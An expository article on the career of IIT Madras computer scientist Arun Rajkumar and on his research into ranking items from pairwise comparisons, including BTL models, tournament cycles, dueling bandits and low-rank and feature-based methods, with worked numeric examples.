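# Arun Rajkumar: career and research on ranking from pairwise comparisons

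## His career and the problem he works on

Arun Rajkumar is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), in Chennai. He works on the theory of machine learning, mainly on ranking from pairwise comparisons, which means putting many items in order when the only evidence is judgements or contests between two items at a time. He took up the problem during his doctorate at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, continued working on it during three years in an industrial laboratory, and has published on it regularly since. Most of this work is mathematical. Many methods for turning comparisons into a ranking already existed when he started, some of them decades old, and much of his research is about when they can go wrong.

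### Education and posts

Rajkumar grew up in Neyveli, a small industrial town in Tamil Nadu, and studied computer science at PSG College in Coimbatore. According to Jain (2021), in *Meet Dr. Arun Rajkumar*, he chose the subject because of its basis in mathematics, took a job at the networking company Cisco after graduating, and soon decided to continue studying. IISc admitted him for a master's degree by research. His entry in Vidwan, a register of researchers run by the Indian government, lists a 2011 gold medal for the best master's thesis by research (*Dr Arun Rajkumar*).

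He stayed at IISc for a PhD in machine learning under Shivani Agarwal. His early papers were on other topics, and he began publishing on ranking in 2014, which then became his main subject. The first entry in his *List of Publications*, from 2010, is about a method that sorts documents into themes and how to choose the number of themes. A 2012 paper with Agarwal gives a procedure for several parties to train a classifier together, with a mathematical guarantee that the result reveals very little about any single record. He submitted his thesis in 2016, but its official date is 2018 because IISc archived it only in July of that year.

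By then he had been in industry for some time. He worked as a research scientist at the Xerox Research Center in Bangalore for about three years, during which the laboratory, set up by Xerox in 2009, changed hands. Conduent's *Form 10-K* records that Xerox spun off its business-services arm as a separate company, Conduent, on 31 December 2016. The Indian laboratory went with the new company. Business Standard's *Conduent appoints Lokesh Prasad as CEO of India*, from March 2017, describes Conduent Labs India as a "legacy Xerox research center". Rajkumar seems to have kept the same job under the new employer, and the award he won for his research in 2017 came from Conduent.

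Rajkumar's papers from his time at Xerox and just after cover a wide range of topics. Several, mostly with Himanshu Bhatt and Shourya Roy, are about domain adaptation for text. A classifier trained to spot complaints in book reviews will do worse on reviews of kitchen appliances, where people complain in different words. Domain adaptation tries to reuse what still applies so that nobody has to label a new set of reviews by hand. A 2017 paper with Koyel Mukherjee and Theja Tulabandhula is about dividing people into compatible groups when their compatibility has to be learned from data. Another paper from that year, with U. N. Niranjan and Tulabandhula, is about recovering a low-rank matrix (a table determined by far fewer numbers than it has entries) that has been corrupted by gross errors. Low-rank matrices also matter in his ranking research. A paper with Arun Verma, Manjesh Hanawal and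 Raman Sankaran, published after Rajkumar had left for IIT Madras, appeared at NeurIPS 2019, one of the main machine learning conferences. It is about allocating a limited resource when part of the feedback is hidden. For example, a police officer patrolling a street may prevent the offence that would have shown how dangerous the street was.

He joined the institute's Department of Computer Science and Engineering as an assistant professor on 1 March 2019, according to IIT Madras' *Dr. Arun Rajkumar joined the department faculty* (2019). He has since changed departments. IIT Madras' *Arun Rajkumar*, a faculty page that was live in spring 2026, lists him as an assistant professor with an address in Data Science and AI, and there is no sign of a promotion since. The date of the move is unclear. The page for a course he taught in July 2024 still gave his affiliation as Computer Science, but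 biographies on course pages are often out of date.

At IIT Madras he belongs to the Machine Learning Theory (MALT) Lab, along with Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy, who also took his doctorate under Agarwal at IISc. In the joint publication list in the lab's *Research Areas*, Ramaswamy's entries are mostly about classification, while Rajkumar's are mostly about ranking, with some on how influence spreads through networks and on decisions under uncertainty. One of these other papers, written with Anant Shah in 2021, extends the classic ski rental problem of whether to rent or buy equipment without knowing how long one will need it. By 2023 Rajkumar was also publishing on wireless links, tutoring software and predicting how metals deform.

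In 2021 he gave tutorials on preference learning at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, and at PAKDD, which specialises in data mining. Dev Yashpal Sheth presented the PAKDD tutorial with him. He received the Young Faculty Recognition Award in 2022. Outside research he writes scripts for the theatre, and according to Jain, he believes this has contributed to his research ideas.

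### Teaching

Rajkumar has reached far more people through his teaching than through his theoretical work. He teaches *Introduction to Machine Learning (Tamil)* on NPTEL, a platform through which the Indian Institutes of Technology and IISc offer free courses. He lectures in spoken Tamil but keeps the technical terms, assignments and examinations in English, so students can follow the explanations in their first language and still read the textbooks afterwards. The January 2022 run lasted four weeks and enrolled 10,298 people, and another run enrolled 5,560. By July 2024 he had doubled the course to eight weeks, with an opening week on linear algebra, probability and optimisation, and 6,434 people enrolled in that run.

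Enrolment is free, so these figures are a poor measure of how many people finished. Examination registrations are a better guide, since the examination costs 1,000 rupees and candidates sit it in person. In 2024, 1,036 people registered for it, about 16% of those enrolled.

He also teaches in the institute's online Bachelor of Science programme, which had more than 42,000 active learners in June 2026 (Gupta, 2026, *IIT Madras*). *Machine Learning Foundations* (Ramaswamy, Rajkumar and LA) covers the calculus, linear algebra, optimisation and probability that later courses assume. The next course covers machine learning techniques. The third, *Sequential Decision Making* (Rajkumar), is closer to his research. It spends twelve weeks on problems where a learner must choose repeatedly and improve from the feedback, including bandit problems, in which the learner sees the outcome only of the option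 it picked.

### Why compare two at a time

Suppose a school wants to rank fifty essays. It could ask a teacher to list all fifty from best to worst, but there are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ possible lists, and to produce a good one the teacher has to keep a great many essays in mind at once. The school could instead show the teacher two essays at a time and ask which is better. In his thesis, *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rajkumar (2018) cites a finding from psychology that when there are many items, people find it easier to compare pairs than to give a complete ranking.

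Comparing pairs also has practical advantages. A school can divide the 1,225 pairs from fifty essays among its whole staff, and the teachers need not agree on what seven out of ten means. Some data, such as football league results, already come as comparisons between pairs.

The school then has many pairwise judgments instead of a ranking, and some of them will conflict, because teachers disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Results in sport can conflict too, because the weaker side sometimes wins. Someone has to combine the judgments into one list, and the same problem comes up in elections, recommendation systems and document search.

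### The pairwise preference matrix

Rajkumar treats each pairwise comparison as the toss of a weighted coin. For every pair of items $i$ and $j$, $j$ beats $i$ with a fixed probability $P_{ij}$. (Many other papers reverse the indices.) If draws are impossible, $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$. These probabilities form the pairwise preference matrix, $P$.

In practice, $P$ is unknown, and a ranking has to be inferred from wins and losses. Suppose one essay has a 60% chance of beating another in each comparison. After 11 independent comparisons, there is about a 25% chance that the worse essay has won more of them, and after 101 the chance is about 2%. The number of comparisons a method needs to reach a good ranking with high probability is called its sample complexity, and it grows as the true probabilities get closer to one half.

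The coin is an idealisation. It assumes that a team is as good in May as it was in September, and that the fortieth pair of essays gets the same attention as the first. It also pools the judges. If 60% of teachers always prefer one essay and 40% always prefer the other, asking a randomly chosen teacher gives the same probabilities as asking a single teacher who picks the first essay 60% of the time. This is harmless for many purposes, but it means $P$ describes the population of judges and may not describe any individual judge.

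### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

With no restrictions at all, fifty essays need 1,225 separate probabilities. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model cuts this down by giving each item a single positive score $w$ and making its chance of winning its share of the two scores:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

An item with score 3 therefore beats an item with score 1 with probability $3/(3+1)$, or 75%. If a third item has score 2, the three scores determine the whole matrix, shown in the table below. Each entry is the chance that the column's item beats the row's item.

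| | a (score 3) | b (score 2) | c (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| **b** | 0.60 | – | 0.33 |
| **c** | 0.75 | 0.67 | – |

Only the ratios between scores matter, so multiplying all three by ten would not change the table. To rank the items, one estimates their scores from the data and sorts the items by score.

This simplicity limits which probabilities BTL can represent. Under BTL the odds multiply along a chain. Here the odds of $a$ against $b$ are 3 to 2 and those of $b$ against $c$ are 2 to 1, so the odds of $a$ against $c$ must be 3 to 1. If $a$ really beats $c$ only 55% of the time, perhaps because $c$ is good at exactly what $a$ is bad at, then no choice of scores will reproduce all three probabilities. The order $a$, $b$, $c$ would still be correct, since each item beats those below it more than half the time. But a method built for BTL might not find that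 order, and Rajkumar's thesis takes up this sort of question.

### Cycles and tournaments

There is a worse possibility. Let "beats" mean "wins more than half the time". Then $a$ may beat $b$, $b$ may beat $c$, and $c$ may beat $a$. BTL rules this out, because a score cannot be higher than another and also lower, but real preferences can do it easily, and without anyone being confused. Take three voters:

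- The first prefers $a$ to $b$ to $c$.
- The second prefers $b$ to $c$ to $a$.
- The third prefers $c$ to $a$ to $b$.

Each of the three has a sensible ranking, but two of them prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$, so the majority preferences form a loop. Preferences with no such loop are called acyclic.

Loops are easier to study if we ignore the sizes of the probabilities and record only which item in each pair beats the other more than half the time. This record is called a tournament. Three items allow eight tournaments. Six are acyclic, one for each way of ordering the items, and the other two are the loop in either direction. The acyclic share falls quickly as items are added, and with five items only 120 of the 1,024 possible tournaments are acyclic. These counts don't measure how often cycles occur in real data, where some items may simply be better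 than others, but they do show how many possibilities a theory excludes when it assumes that preferences are acyclic.

An acyclic tournament has an obvious right answer, the one ranking that agrees with every pair, but no ranking does so when there is a cycle. The natural fallback is to choose the ranking with the least pairwise disagreement error, which measures how far a ranking contradicts the majority direction of the pairs. With the three voters above, the order $a$, $b$, $c$ contradicts one majority, the preference for $c$ over $a$. The orders $b$, $c$, $a$ and $c$, $a$, $b$ also contradict one each, so all three tie and any of the items could come first.

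If a fourth item, $d$, loses to all the others, the first three still form a cycle, but any ranking that puts $d$ above one of them is clearly wrong. So a method can get something right even when no perfect ranking exists, provided there is a way to decide which items belong near the top. Voting theorists have rules for this, called tournament solutions, which pick a set of winners from a tournament even when it has cycles. Rajkumar uses them in the second part of his thesis, after a first part on acyclic preferences. The third part covers collections too large to compare every pair.

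## Doctoral research: when ranking methods work and when they fail

In his thesis, Rajkumar worked out which conditions on the pairwise preference matrix $P$ let each well-known method find a good ranking, and he designed new methods for cases where the existing ones fail.

### Acyclic preferences

The first part of the thesis covers the case where preferences are acyclic and there is data on every pair of items. Rajkumar calls a ranking optimal if it agrees with the majority on every pair, since this minimises the pairwise disagreement error. A given method may fail to find this ranking even with plenty of data.

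He and Agarwal took this up in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They studied four established methods:

- The Borda method ranks items by their average probability of winning against the others.
- Maximum likelihood under BTL finds the scores that make the observed results most probable.
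- Least squares, or HodgeRank, converts each pair's results into log odds (the logarithm of one item's chance of winning divided by the other's) and finds the scores whose differences fit these best.
- Rank Centrality follows a random walk from losers to winners and ranks items by the long-run share of time the walk spends at each.

They also introduced a fifth method, based on a support vector machine (SVM), a standard tool for separating two groups of points. The table lists, for each condition, the methods they proved will find the optimal ranking given enough comparisons. Each condition is weaker than the one above it.

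| Condition on $P$ | Methods that find the optimal ranking |
|---|---|
| BTL | All five |
| Low-noise | Borda, maximum likelihood, SVM |
| Generalized low-noise | SVM |

Rank Centrality works under BTL because its random walk spends time at each item in proportion to the item's score. At these proportions, the walk moves from $i$ to $j$ at a rate proportional to $w_i \times w_j/(w_i+w_j)$ and moves back at the same rate, so the proportions stay constant. Sorting items by time spent is therefore the same as sorting them by score. Agarwal (2016), in *On Ranking and Choice Models*, notes that Rank Centrality also performs well under a slightly more general condition, but can "fail miserably" beyond it.

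The low-noise condition requires that whenever one item beats another, it also has the higher total chance of winning against the whole field. In symbols, if $P_{ij} > 1/2$, so that $j$ beats $i$, then

$$\sum_k P_{kj} > \sum_k P_{ki}.$$

BTL implies this, because an item with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent. The condition means that Borda agrees with every majority, so Borda's success under it is no surprise. Maximum likelihood's success is more surprising, because the method assumes BTL. But the scores it produces make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, an item with more wins must therefore have a higher score, so the order matches Borda's even when BTL is false.

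Acyclic preferences can easily violate the low-noise condition. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ 51% of the time, $a$ beats $c$ 51% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 99% of the time. The optimal order is $a$, $b$, $c$.

| Item | Borda total | Rank Centrality share | Number of items beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 | 34% | 2 |
| b | 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48 | 54% | 1 |
| c | 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50 | 12% | 0 |

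Borda ranks $b$ first because $b$ almost always beats $c$, even though $a$ beats them both. Rank Centrality, maximum likelihood and least squares also rank $b$ first. More data would make this outcome more certain. The Copeland method, which ranks items by the last column, gets the order right.

Whether $b$ is the wrong choice depends on the purpose of the ranking. Rajkumar's results concern agreement with majorities. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) instead defines the best item as the one most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent, and by that standard $b$ belongs first. The paper defends ranking items by the number of comparisons they win, which here means Borda.

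The SVM method keeps Borda's idea of adding up an item's chances against its opponents, but lets some opponents count for more than others. The generalized low-noise condition requires only that some set of weights $\alpha_k$ exists for which, whenever $j$ beats $i$,

$$\sum_k \alpha_k P_{kj} > \sum_k \alpha_k P_{ki}.$$

Giving every opponent a weight of 1 recovers the low-noise condition. To find the weights, the method takes each pair of items, subtracts one item's list of estimated chances from the other's, and labels the difference by which of the two wins more often. The SVM then searches for weights that separate the two kinds of difference by the widest possible margin. In the example above, putting all the weight on results against $b$ gives the correct order, with $a$ scoring 0.51, $b$ scoring 0.50 (its chance against itself) and $c$ scoring 0.01.

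The 2014 theorem covers matrices that satisfy the generalized low-noise condition. The thesis goes further with an SVM-based method that finds an optimal ranking for every acyclic matrix. For acyclic preferences, Agarwal also suggests topological sorting, which places each item below everything that beats it.

Rajkumar and Agarwal derived explicit sample complexity bounds for all five methods, and their experiments agreed with the theory. If an item's chance of winning is $1/2 + \gamma$, a standard inequality shows that the probability it fails to win a majority of $K$ comparisons is at most $e^{-2K\gamma^2}$. In the example, where the smallest $\gamma$ is 0.01, about 20,000 comparisons of each pair are enough to be 95% sure of the direction of all three pairs. If the smallest $\gamma$ were 0.1, about 200 would be enough.

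### Putting winners first when there are cycles

The second part of the thesis allows cycles, which make it difficult to find the ranking with the least disagreement even when $P$ is known exactly. If an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each pair, the best ranking goes against the fewest arrows, or against the least total weight if some majorities count for more. Removing those arrows must break every cycle, and because cycles overlap, there is no simple way to tell which arrows to remove. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for every case would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

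Rajkumar therefore aimed only to rank the good items ahead of the rest. Tournament solutions define which items count as good. The simplest case is a Condorcet winner, an item that beats every other, but a tournament with cycles may not have one. The top cycle and the Copeland set always exist. The top cycle is the smallest set of items whose members all beat everything outside it, and the Copeland set contains the items that beat the most others.

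In the loop, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. If a fourth item $d$ beats $c$ but loses to $a$ and $b$, the top cycle contains all four items, because no smaller group beats everything outside it. The Copeland set contains only $a$ and $b$, which have two wins each.

| Item | Beats | Wins | Share of time in the unweighted walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d | 2 | 40% |
| b | c, d | 2 | 30% |
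| c | a | 1 | 20% |
| d | c | 1 | 10% |

In *Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences*, Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues (2015) showed that existing methods can fail to put even a Condorcet winner first. The 51% example is one such case, since $a$ is a Condorcet winner there. They also gave algorithms that put the winners first given enough data. The thesis describes three such algorithms.

Matrix Copeland uses the data to estimate which item wins each pair, counts how many others each item beats, and sorts by the count. This puts the Copeland set first. It also puts the top cycle ahead of everything else. If $m$ of the $n$ items are in the top cycle, each of them beats all $n-m$ items outside it. An item outside it can beat only the others outside, so it has at most $n-m-1$ wins.

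Unweighted Markov uses a random walk, as Rank Centrality does, but ignores the sizes of the majorities. At each step the walk picks an opponent at random and moves there if that opponent beats the current item. The last column of the table gives the long-run share of time the walk spends at each item. These shares break the tie between $a$ and $b$. They also put $c$ above $d$, because $c$'s one win is over $a$, where the walk spends the most time. The walk can never leave the top cycle once it enters, so every item outside has a long-run share of zero. In an acyclic tournament, the walk therefore stops at the best item and gives no order for the others.

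Parametric Markov takes the sizes of the majorities into account, with a parameter that controls how much they matter. Rajkumar proved that this method and matrix Copeland also minimise disagreement for certain classes of acyclic preferences.

Ignoring the sizes of majorities makes matrix Copeland less reliable when there are few comparisons. In the 51% example, $b$ will be ahead of $a$ about 38% of the time after 100 comparisons, and matrix Copeland will then count this as a full win for $b$. The 2015 paper gives sample complexity bounds for its algorithms and, as a by-product, a better bound for Rank Centrality under BTL, which settled a question the 2014 paper had left open. Random walks remain a popular way to handle cycles. For example, *BallotRank* (2026) adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, into a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

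### Choosing which pairs to compare

A search engine testing several ways of ordering its results can choose which two to compare next, whereas the methods described so far have no control over which pairs are compared. Researchers call learning from comparisons chosen this way the dueling bandits problem. In each round, the learner picks a pair and receives the result, with the aim of settling on good items quickly.

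*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that the usual measure of failure is regret, the total over all rounds of how far the chosen items fall short of the best one. A learner that has found the best item can keep comparing it with itself and incur no more regret. When there are cycles, there may be no single best item. In *Dueling Bandits* (2016), Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal replaced the best item with the winning set of a tournament solution, so that choosing two members of the set adds no regret. They gave algorithms for three tournament solutions: the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set. The uncovered set leaves out any item for which some other item beats both it and everything it beats. In the four-item example it leaves out $d$, because $b$ beats both $d$ and $c$.

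Their algorithm, UCB-TS, keeps an optimistic estimate of each item's chance of beating each other item, equal to the observed share of wins plus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the pair is compared more often. If this estimate is below one half, the algorithm treats the pair as decided. In each round it looks for an item that could belong to the winning set if the undecided pairs were decided in its favor, then chooses the opponent most likely to rule that item out.

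With high probability, the total regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$C + 4\alpha \ln T \sum_{(i,j)} \frac{r_{ij}}{\Delta_{ij}^2}.$$

The sum covers every pair in which at least one item is outside the winning set. The term $r_{ij}$ is the regret from comparing $i$ with $j$, $\Delta_{ij}$ is how far the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is from one half, and $\alpha$ sets how much the algorithm explores. The constant $C$ depends on $\alpha$, the number of items and the permitted chance of failure, but not on $T$. The second term grows with the logarithm of $T$, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it. The bound holds at every $T$, so the algorithm can run without the number of rounds being set in advance. Many earlier algorithms required that number to determine when to stop exploring.

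Close pairs add the most to the bound, since $\Delta_{ij}$ appears squared in the denominator. In the published reviews of *Dueling Bandits* (2016), reviewers pointed out that the bound also grows with the square of the number of items, whereas the bound for RUCB, an earlier algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner, grows only linearly. They liked the paper, mainly for a proof that could be reused for other tournament solutions, but some found the experiments weak. These involved fewer than 20 items, and the new algorithms did only slightly better than RUCB.

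### Many items and few comparisons

A thousand items make 499,500 pairs, usually too many to compare. In the third part of his thesis, Rajkumar aimed to rank $n$ items well from only about $n \log n$ pairs chosen at random. For a thousand items, this is roughly 6,900 pairs times an unspecified constant.

Ranking $n$ items is hard with many fewer than $n \log n$ compared pairs. If the pairs are chosen at random, it takes about half that many before every item is likely to appear at least once, and no method can place an item that has never been compared. Earlier researchers had shown that about $n \log n$ pairs are enough under BTL and under the noisy permutation model, in which every comparison has the same fixed chance of contradicting the true ranking. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *When Can We Rank Well from Comparisons...?*, proved the same for a much broader class of preferences, using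 a method they called low-rank pairwise ranking.

The method relies on the fact that a simple transformation can expose structure that $P$ itself hides. Under BTL, taking the log odds of each entry (the logit transform) gives

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \ln w_j - \ln w_i.$$

Every row of the transformed matrix is therefore the same list of log scores, shifted by a constant. Each row is a combination of that list and a list of ones, so the matrix has rank at most two. In the Thurstone model, each item's performance varies along a bell curve and the better performance wins. This model's matrix becomes low-rank in the same way under a different transform. Rajkumar and Agarwal allowed any suitable transform and also higher ranks, so an item may have several characteristics that matter differently against different opponents.

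The method has four steps:

1. Choose about $n \log n$ pairs at random, compare each about $\log n$ times, and record the share of wins.
2. Apply the transform to each of these shares.
3. Fill in the missing entries with a low-rank matrix that fits the known ones. This is matrix completion, the technique that recommendation systems use to predict how someone would rate a film they have not seen.
4. Reverse the transform and rank the items from the completed matrix.

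For a thousand items, the first step takes about 48,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, while comparing every possible pair the same number of times would take about 3.5 million. Seven or so comparisons per pair reduce the noise in each entry but still leave a good deal of it. An item with a 90% chance of winning each comparison will win all seven almost half the time. The log odds of a perfect record are infinite, so anyone using the logit transform has to cap such estimates.

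Low rank does not rule out cycles. With three items, the log-odds matrix always has rank at most two, even when the preferences form a cycle. Agarwal therefore lists both low rank and acyclic preferences as conditions for the guarantee. The guarantee is for a good ranking, which may contain some mistakes, whereas the 2014 bounds were for finding the optimal ranking exactly.

The assumptions about the data may be harder to satisfy. The theory assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random, but chess players mostly meet opponents of similar strength, and customers compare products that a shop has put side by side. The user must also choose a transform under which the matrix has low rank, and a small sample gives only limited evidence for that choice. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) avoids the low-rank assumption. Its method assumes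 only that a consistent overall ranking exists, and it can still work when many pairs are missing. Rajkumar later used information about the items to reduce the number of comparisons needed, in work with U. N. Niranjan that he began at Xerox.

### Learning from data that several owners keep private

Before he turned to ranking, Rajkumar worked with Agarwal on how several parties, such as hospitals, can train one classifier without revealing individual records. Differential privacy formalizes this requirement by ensuring that adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result only slightly.

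In 2010, Manas Pathak and colleagues had proposed a solution in which each owner trains a classifier on its own data, and a cryptographic procedure averages the classifiers and adds noise. The quality of the result depends on the number of owners and how the data is divided among them. For example, a hospital with 50 patients may produce a poor classifier, but a plain average gives it the same weight as one from a hospital with 50,000.

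Rajkumar and Agarwal (2012), in *A Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multiparty Classification*, trained a single classifier on the combined objective instead. Stochastic gradient descent improves a classifier through many small corrections, each based on a small part of the data. Private versions add random noise so the corrections do not expose individual records. Their guarantee on the classifier's accuracy for new cases does not depend on the number of owners or the size of their data sets. In exchange, they accepted a slightly weaker form of differential privacy than Pathak's. Their experiments supported the theory.

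Later researchers in private learning saw a more practical drawback in the protocol's need for a trusted third party to run the gradient descent. Owners who distrust one another may not be able to agree on one. Later methods removed this need by having the owners combine their updates under encryption.

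## Ranking research at Xerox and IIT Madras

The ranking methods in Rajkumar's thesis use only the results of comparisons. If a shop added a phone that differed from an existing one only in its battery, these methods would need new comparisons to rank it. At Xerox he began using descriptions of the items to avoid this. At IIT Madras he returned to cyclic preferences and also studied voters who lie.

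### Using what is known about the items

Niranjan and Rajkumar (2017), in *Inductive Pairwise Ranking*, describe each item by a list of $d$ known numbers, its features. For a car, these might record the engine and the transmission. U. N. Niranjan, of the University of California, Irvine, did part of the work as an intern at Xerox. In their feature low-rank model, each item has an "energy" against each opponent, and the item with the lower energy is more likely to win:

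$$\ln\frac{\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ beats } i)} = E_{ji} - E_{ij}, \qquad E_{ij} = f_i^\top w + f_i^\top W f_j.$$

Here $f_i$ is the list of item $i$'s features. The first term of the energy depends only on the item itself, as a BTL score does. The second term lets features matter differently against different opponents, so the model can represent cycles. The unknowns are the $d$ numbers in $w$ and the $d^2$ numbers in $W$. Five features give 30 unknowns, regardless of the number of items.

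The thesis's low-rank pairwise ranking method fills in a table with a row for every item. Inductive Pairwise Ranking instead estimates a much smaller table with a row for every feature, uses it to predict the result of every pair, and sorts the items by the Copeland method. It can also rank a new item that nobody has compared with anything.

The method needs about $d^2 \log n$ different pairs, while low-rank pairwise ranking needs about $n \log n$. For a thousand items with five features, this is roughly 170 pairs instead of 6,900, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be very large because the requirement grows with the inverse fourth power of the log odds of the most evenly matched pair. If the better item in that pair wins 51% of the time instead of 60%, the bound is about 10,000 times higher. Some pairs are likely to be that close when a few features describe thousands of items.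 The theorem also assumes acyclic preferences, although the model allows cycles.

In simulations with 500 items, the new method beat low-rank pairwise ranking in every setting. Niranjan and Rajkumar tested it on surveys about sushi and cars, and reported good rankings from as little as 10% of the comparisons. Over five runs on the sushi data, it usually got two of the four most popular dishes right, which the method without features did not always do.

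These surveys are too small to test the main claim. Each covers ten items, which make only 45 pairs. The sushi have six features, so $d^2 \log n$ is about 83, more than the number of pairs. The results suggest that features help, but they don't show how the number of comparisons needed grows in a large collection.

Rajkumar wrote his next paper on features with Aadirupa Saha, then at IISc. They circulated a first version, *Ranking with Features* (2018), while he was at Conduent, and published the work as *A Graph Theoretic Approach for Preference Learning with Feature Information* (2024). Their model is a simpler extension of BTL in which the log of an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. This rules out cycles but lets the method use relationships between items. If one item's features are a known combination of other items' features, its log score is the same combination of their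 log scores, so the method can rank it without any comparisons involving it.

Saha and Rajkumar represent these relationships as a graph that links related items. The number of pairs they need to compare depends on $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of items with no links between them. They assume that the features of the items in this set are independent of one another and determine the features of all the rest. Comparing about $\alpha \log \alpha$ pairs is then enough, provided that the features and the chosen pairs also meet some technical conditions.

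Suppose 500 items fall into ten groups, and within each group every item's feature list is a multiple of the same list. Only ten scores are unknown, so about 23 pairs could be enough, compared with about 3,100 if the requirement were $n \log n$. In simulations of this case, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy hardly changed as the collection grew from 20 items to 500, while the three rival methods needed increasingly more. If the links form a single ring, however, $\alpha$ is about half of $n$, and the requirement is again of order $n \log n$.

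In the proof, the exact probability for each compared pair gives one linear equation in the unknown scores. The scores can be found when each unknown can be matched to its own equation, and Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result about matching two groups, gives the condition for this. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so the method uses the scores that best fit all the equations. It can also rank items across two groups with no comparisons between them, which is impossible under ordinary BTL.

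Saha and Rajkumar also proved a lower bound on the error of any method under their model. In the 2018 version, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of comparisons, with a constant that depends on the features. They say this matches their method's guarantee. Their method made fewer pairwise errors than competing methods on surveys of 20 cars and 100 kinds of sushi, where the model is only an approximation.

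### Which cycles can arise

Rajkumar's two main papers on cycles give each item two numbers instead of a single score. The numbers are the coordinates of an arrow drawn from the centre of a page. The log odds that one item beats another equal the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first item's arrow to the second's. An item is therefore more likely than not to beat any item whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own.

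The smallest cycle needs three arrows of length 1, with $a$ at 0 degrees, $b$ at 120 and $c$ at 240. The angle from $a$ to $b$ is 120 degrees, which has a positive sine (0.87), so $a$ beats $b$. The angles from $b$ to $c$ and from $c$ to $a$ are also 120 degrees, so $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Each beats the next about 70% of the time. BTL is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every item, so all the arrows point into the same half of the page and no cycle can form.

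No fourth arrow can beat all three, because they would all have to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, and they are spread evenly around the circle. For the same reason, no fourth arrow can lose to all three. In *On The Structure of Parametric Tournaments* (NeurIPS 2021), Veerathu and Rajkumar proved that when each item is described by two numbers, no item can beat, or lose to, every member of a three-way cycle.

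In *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (2021, published at ICLR 2022), Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir showed that the tournaments that can be represented with two numbers per item are exactly the locally transitive ones. In these tournaments, the items that any given item beats have no cycle among themselves, and neither do the items that beat it, though the whole tournament may contain cycles.

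One way to see this is to turn some of the arrows by 180 degrees. Turning one arrow reverses all of that item's results. Any locally transitive tournament can be made acyclic by turning the arrows of a suitable group of items, which reverses the results between the group and the other items but leaves the results within the group and among the other items unchanged.

### Ranking when there are cycles

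Finding the ranking with the least pairwise disagreement error is NP-hard in general, but it can be done quickly for these tournaments. Listing the items in order around the circle gives a different ranking for each of the $n$ possible starting points, and Veerathu and Rajkumar proved that one of these rankings has the least error. For 50 essays, this means checking only 50 rankings.

The earlier four-item example, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $a$, and $d$ beats only $c$, is locally transitive. It can be drawn with $a$ at 0 degrees, $b$ at 60, $d$ at 120 and $c$ at 220.

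| Starting point | Ranking | Majorities contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, d, c | 1 |
| b | b, d, c, a | 2 |
| d | d, c, a, b | 3 |
| c | c, a, b, d | 2 |

The best ranking contradicts only the preference for $c$ over $a$. The thesis's unweighted Markov method, which puts $c$ above $d$, contradicts two majorities.

The angles don't have to be known. The 2022 paper uses Quicksort, a standard sorting procedure. It picks any item, puts the items that beat it on one side and the items that lose to it on the other, and repeats this on each side. Starting from $a$ gives $c$, $a$, $b$, $d$, which is the circular order with a different starting point. The last step is to try every starting point. The whole procedure takes time proportional to the square of the number of items.

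Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir examined 114 tournaments from real elections and surveys, each with 5 to 23 items, and found that 76 were locally transitive. Acyclic tournaments are also locally transitive, so this count does not show how often two numbers can represent real cycles.

Other tournaments need more numbers per item. The same paper proves that representing every possible tournament on $n$ items takes at least $\sqrt{n}$ numbers per item. It also gives an upper limit for any particular tournament, which is lower when the items can be ranked so that the contradictions involve only a few of them. For the tournaments in the survey that were not locally transitive and had at most nine items, this limit was four or six.

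Veerathu and Rajkumar handled one common exception by dividing the items into blocks. In tennis, three top players might beat one another in a loop while all three beat everyone else, a pattern that two numbers per player cannot represent. Their local-global model uses arrows within each block and ordinary scores between blocks. Their PairwiseBlockRank algorithm fills in missing results by matrix completion, then ranks the blocks and the items inside them. For $n$ items in $b$ blocks, it needs about $nb \log n$ pairs to put the blocks in the right order, but the theorem does not guarantee the order within a block.

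The gains on real data were small. The table shows the percentage of pairs in held-out data that each method ranked in the wrong order.

| Data | Items | Rank Centrality | Copeland after matrix completion | PairwiseBlockRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DotA (video game) | 757 | 21.5 | 31.1 | 23.0 |
| Tennis | 742 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Sushi, small set | 10 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Sushi, large set | 100 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
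| Jester (jokes) | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

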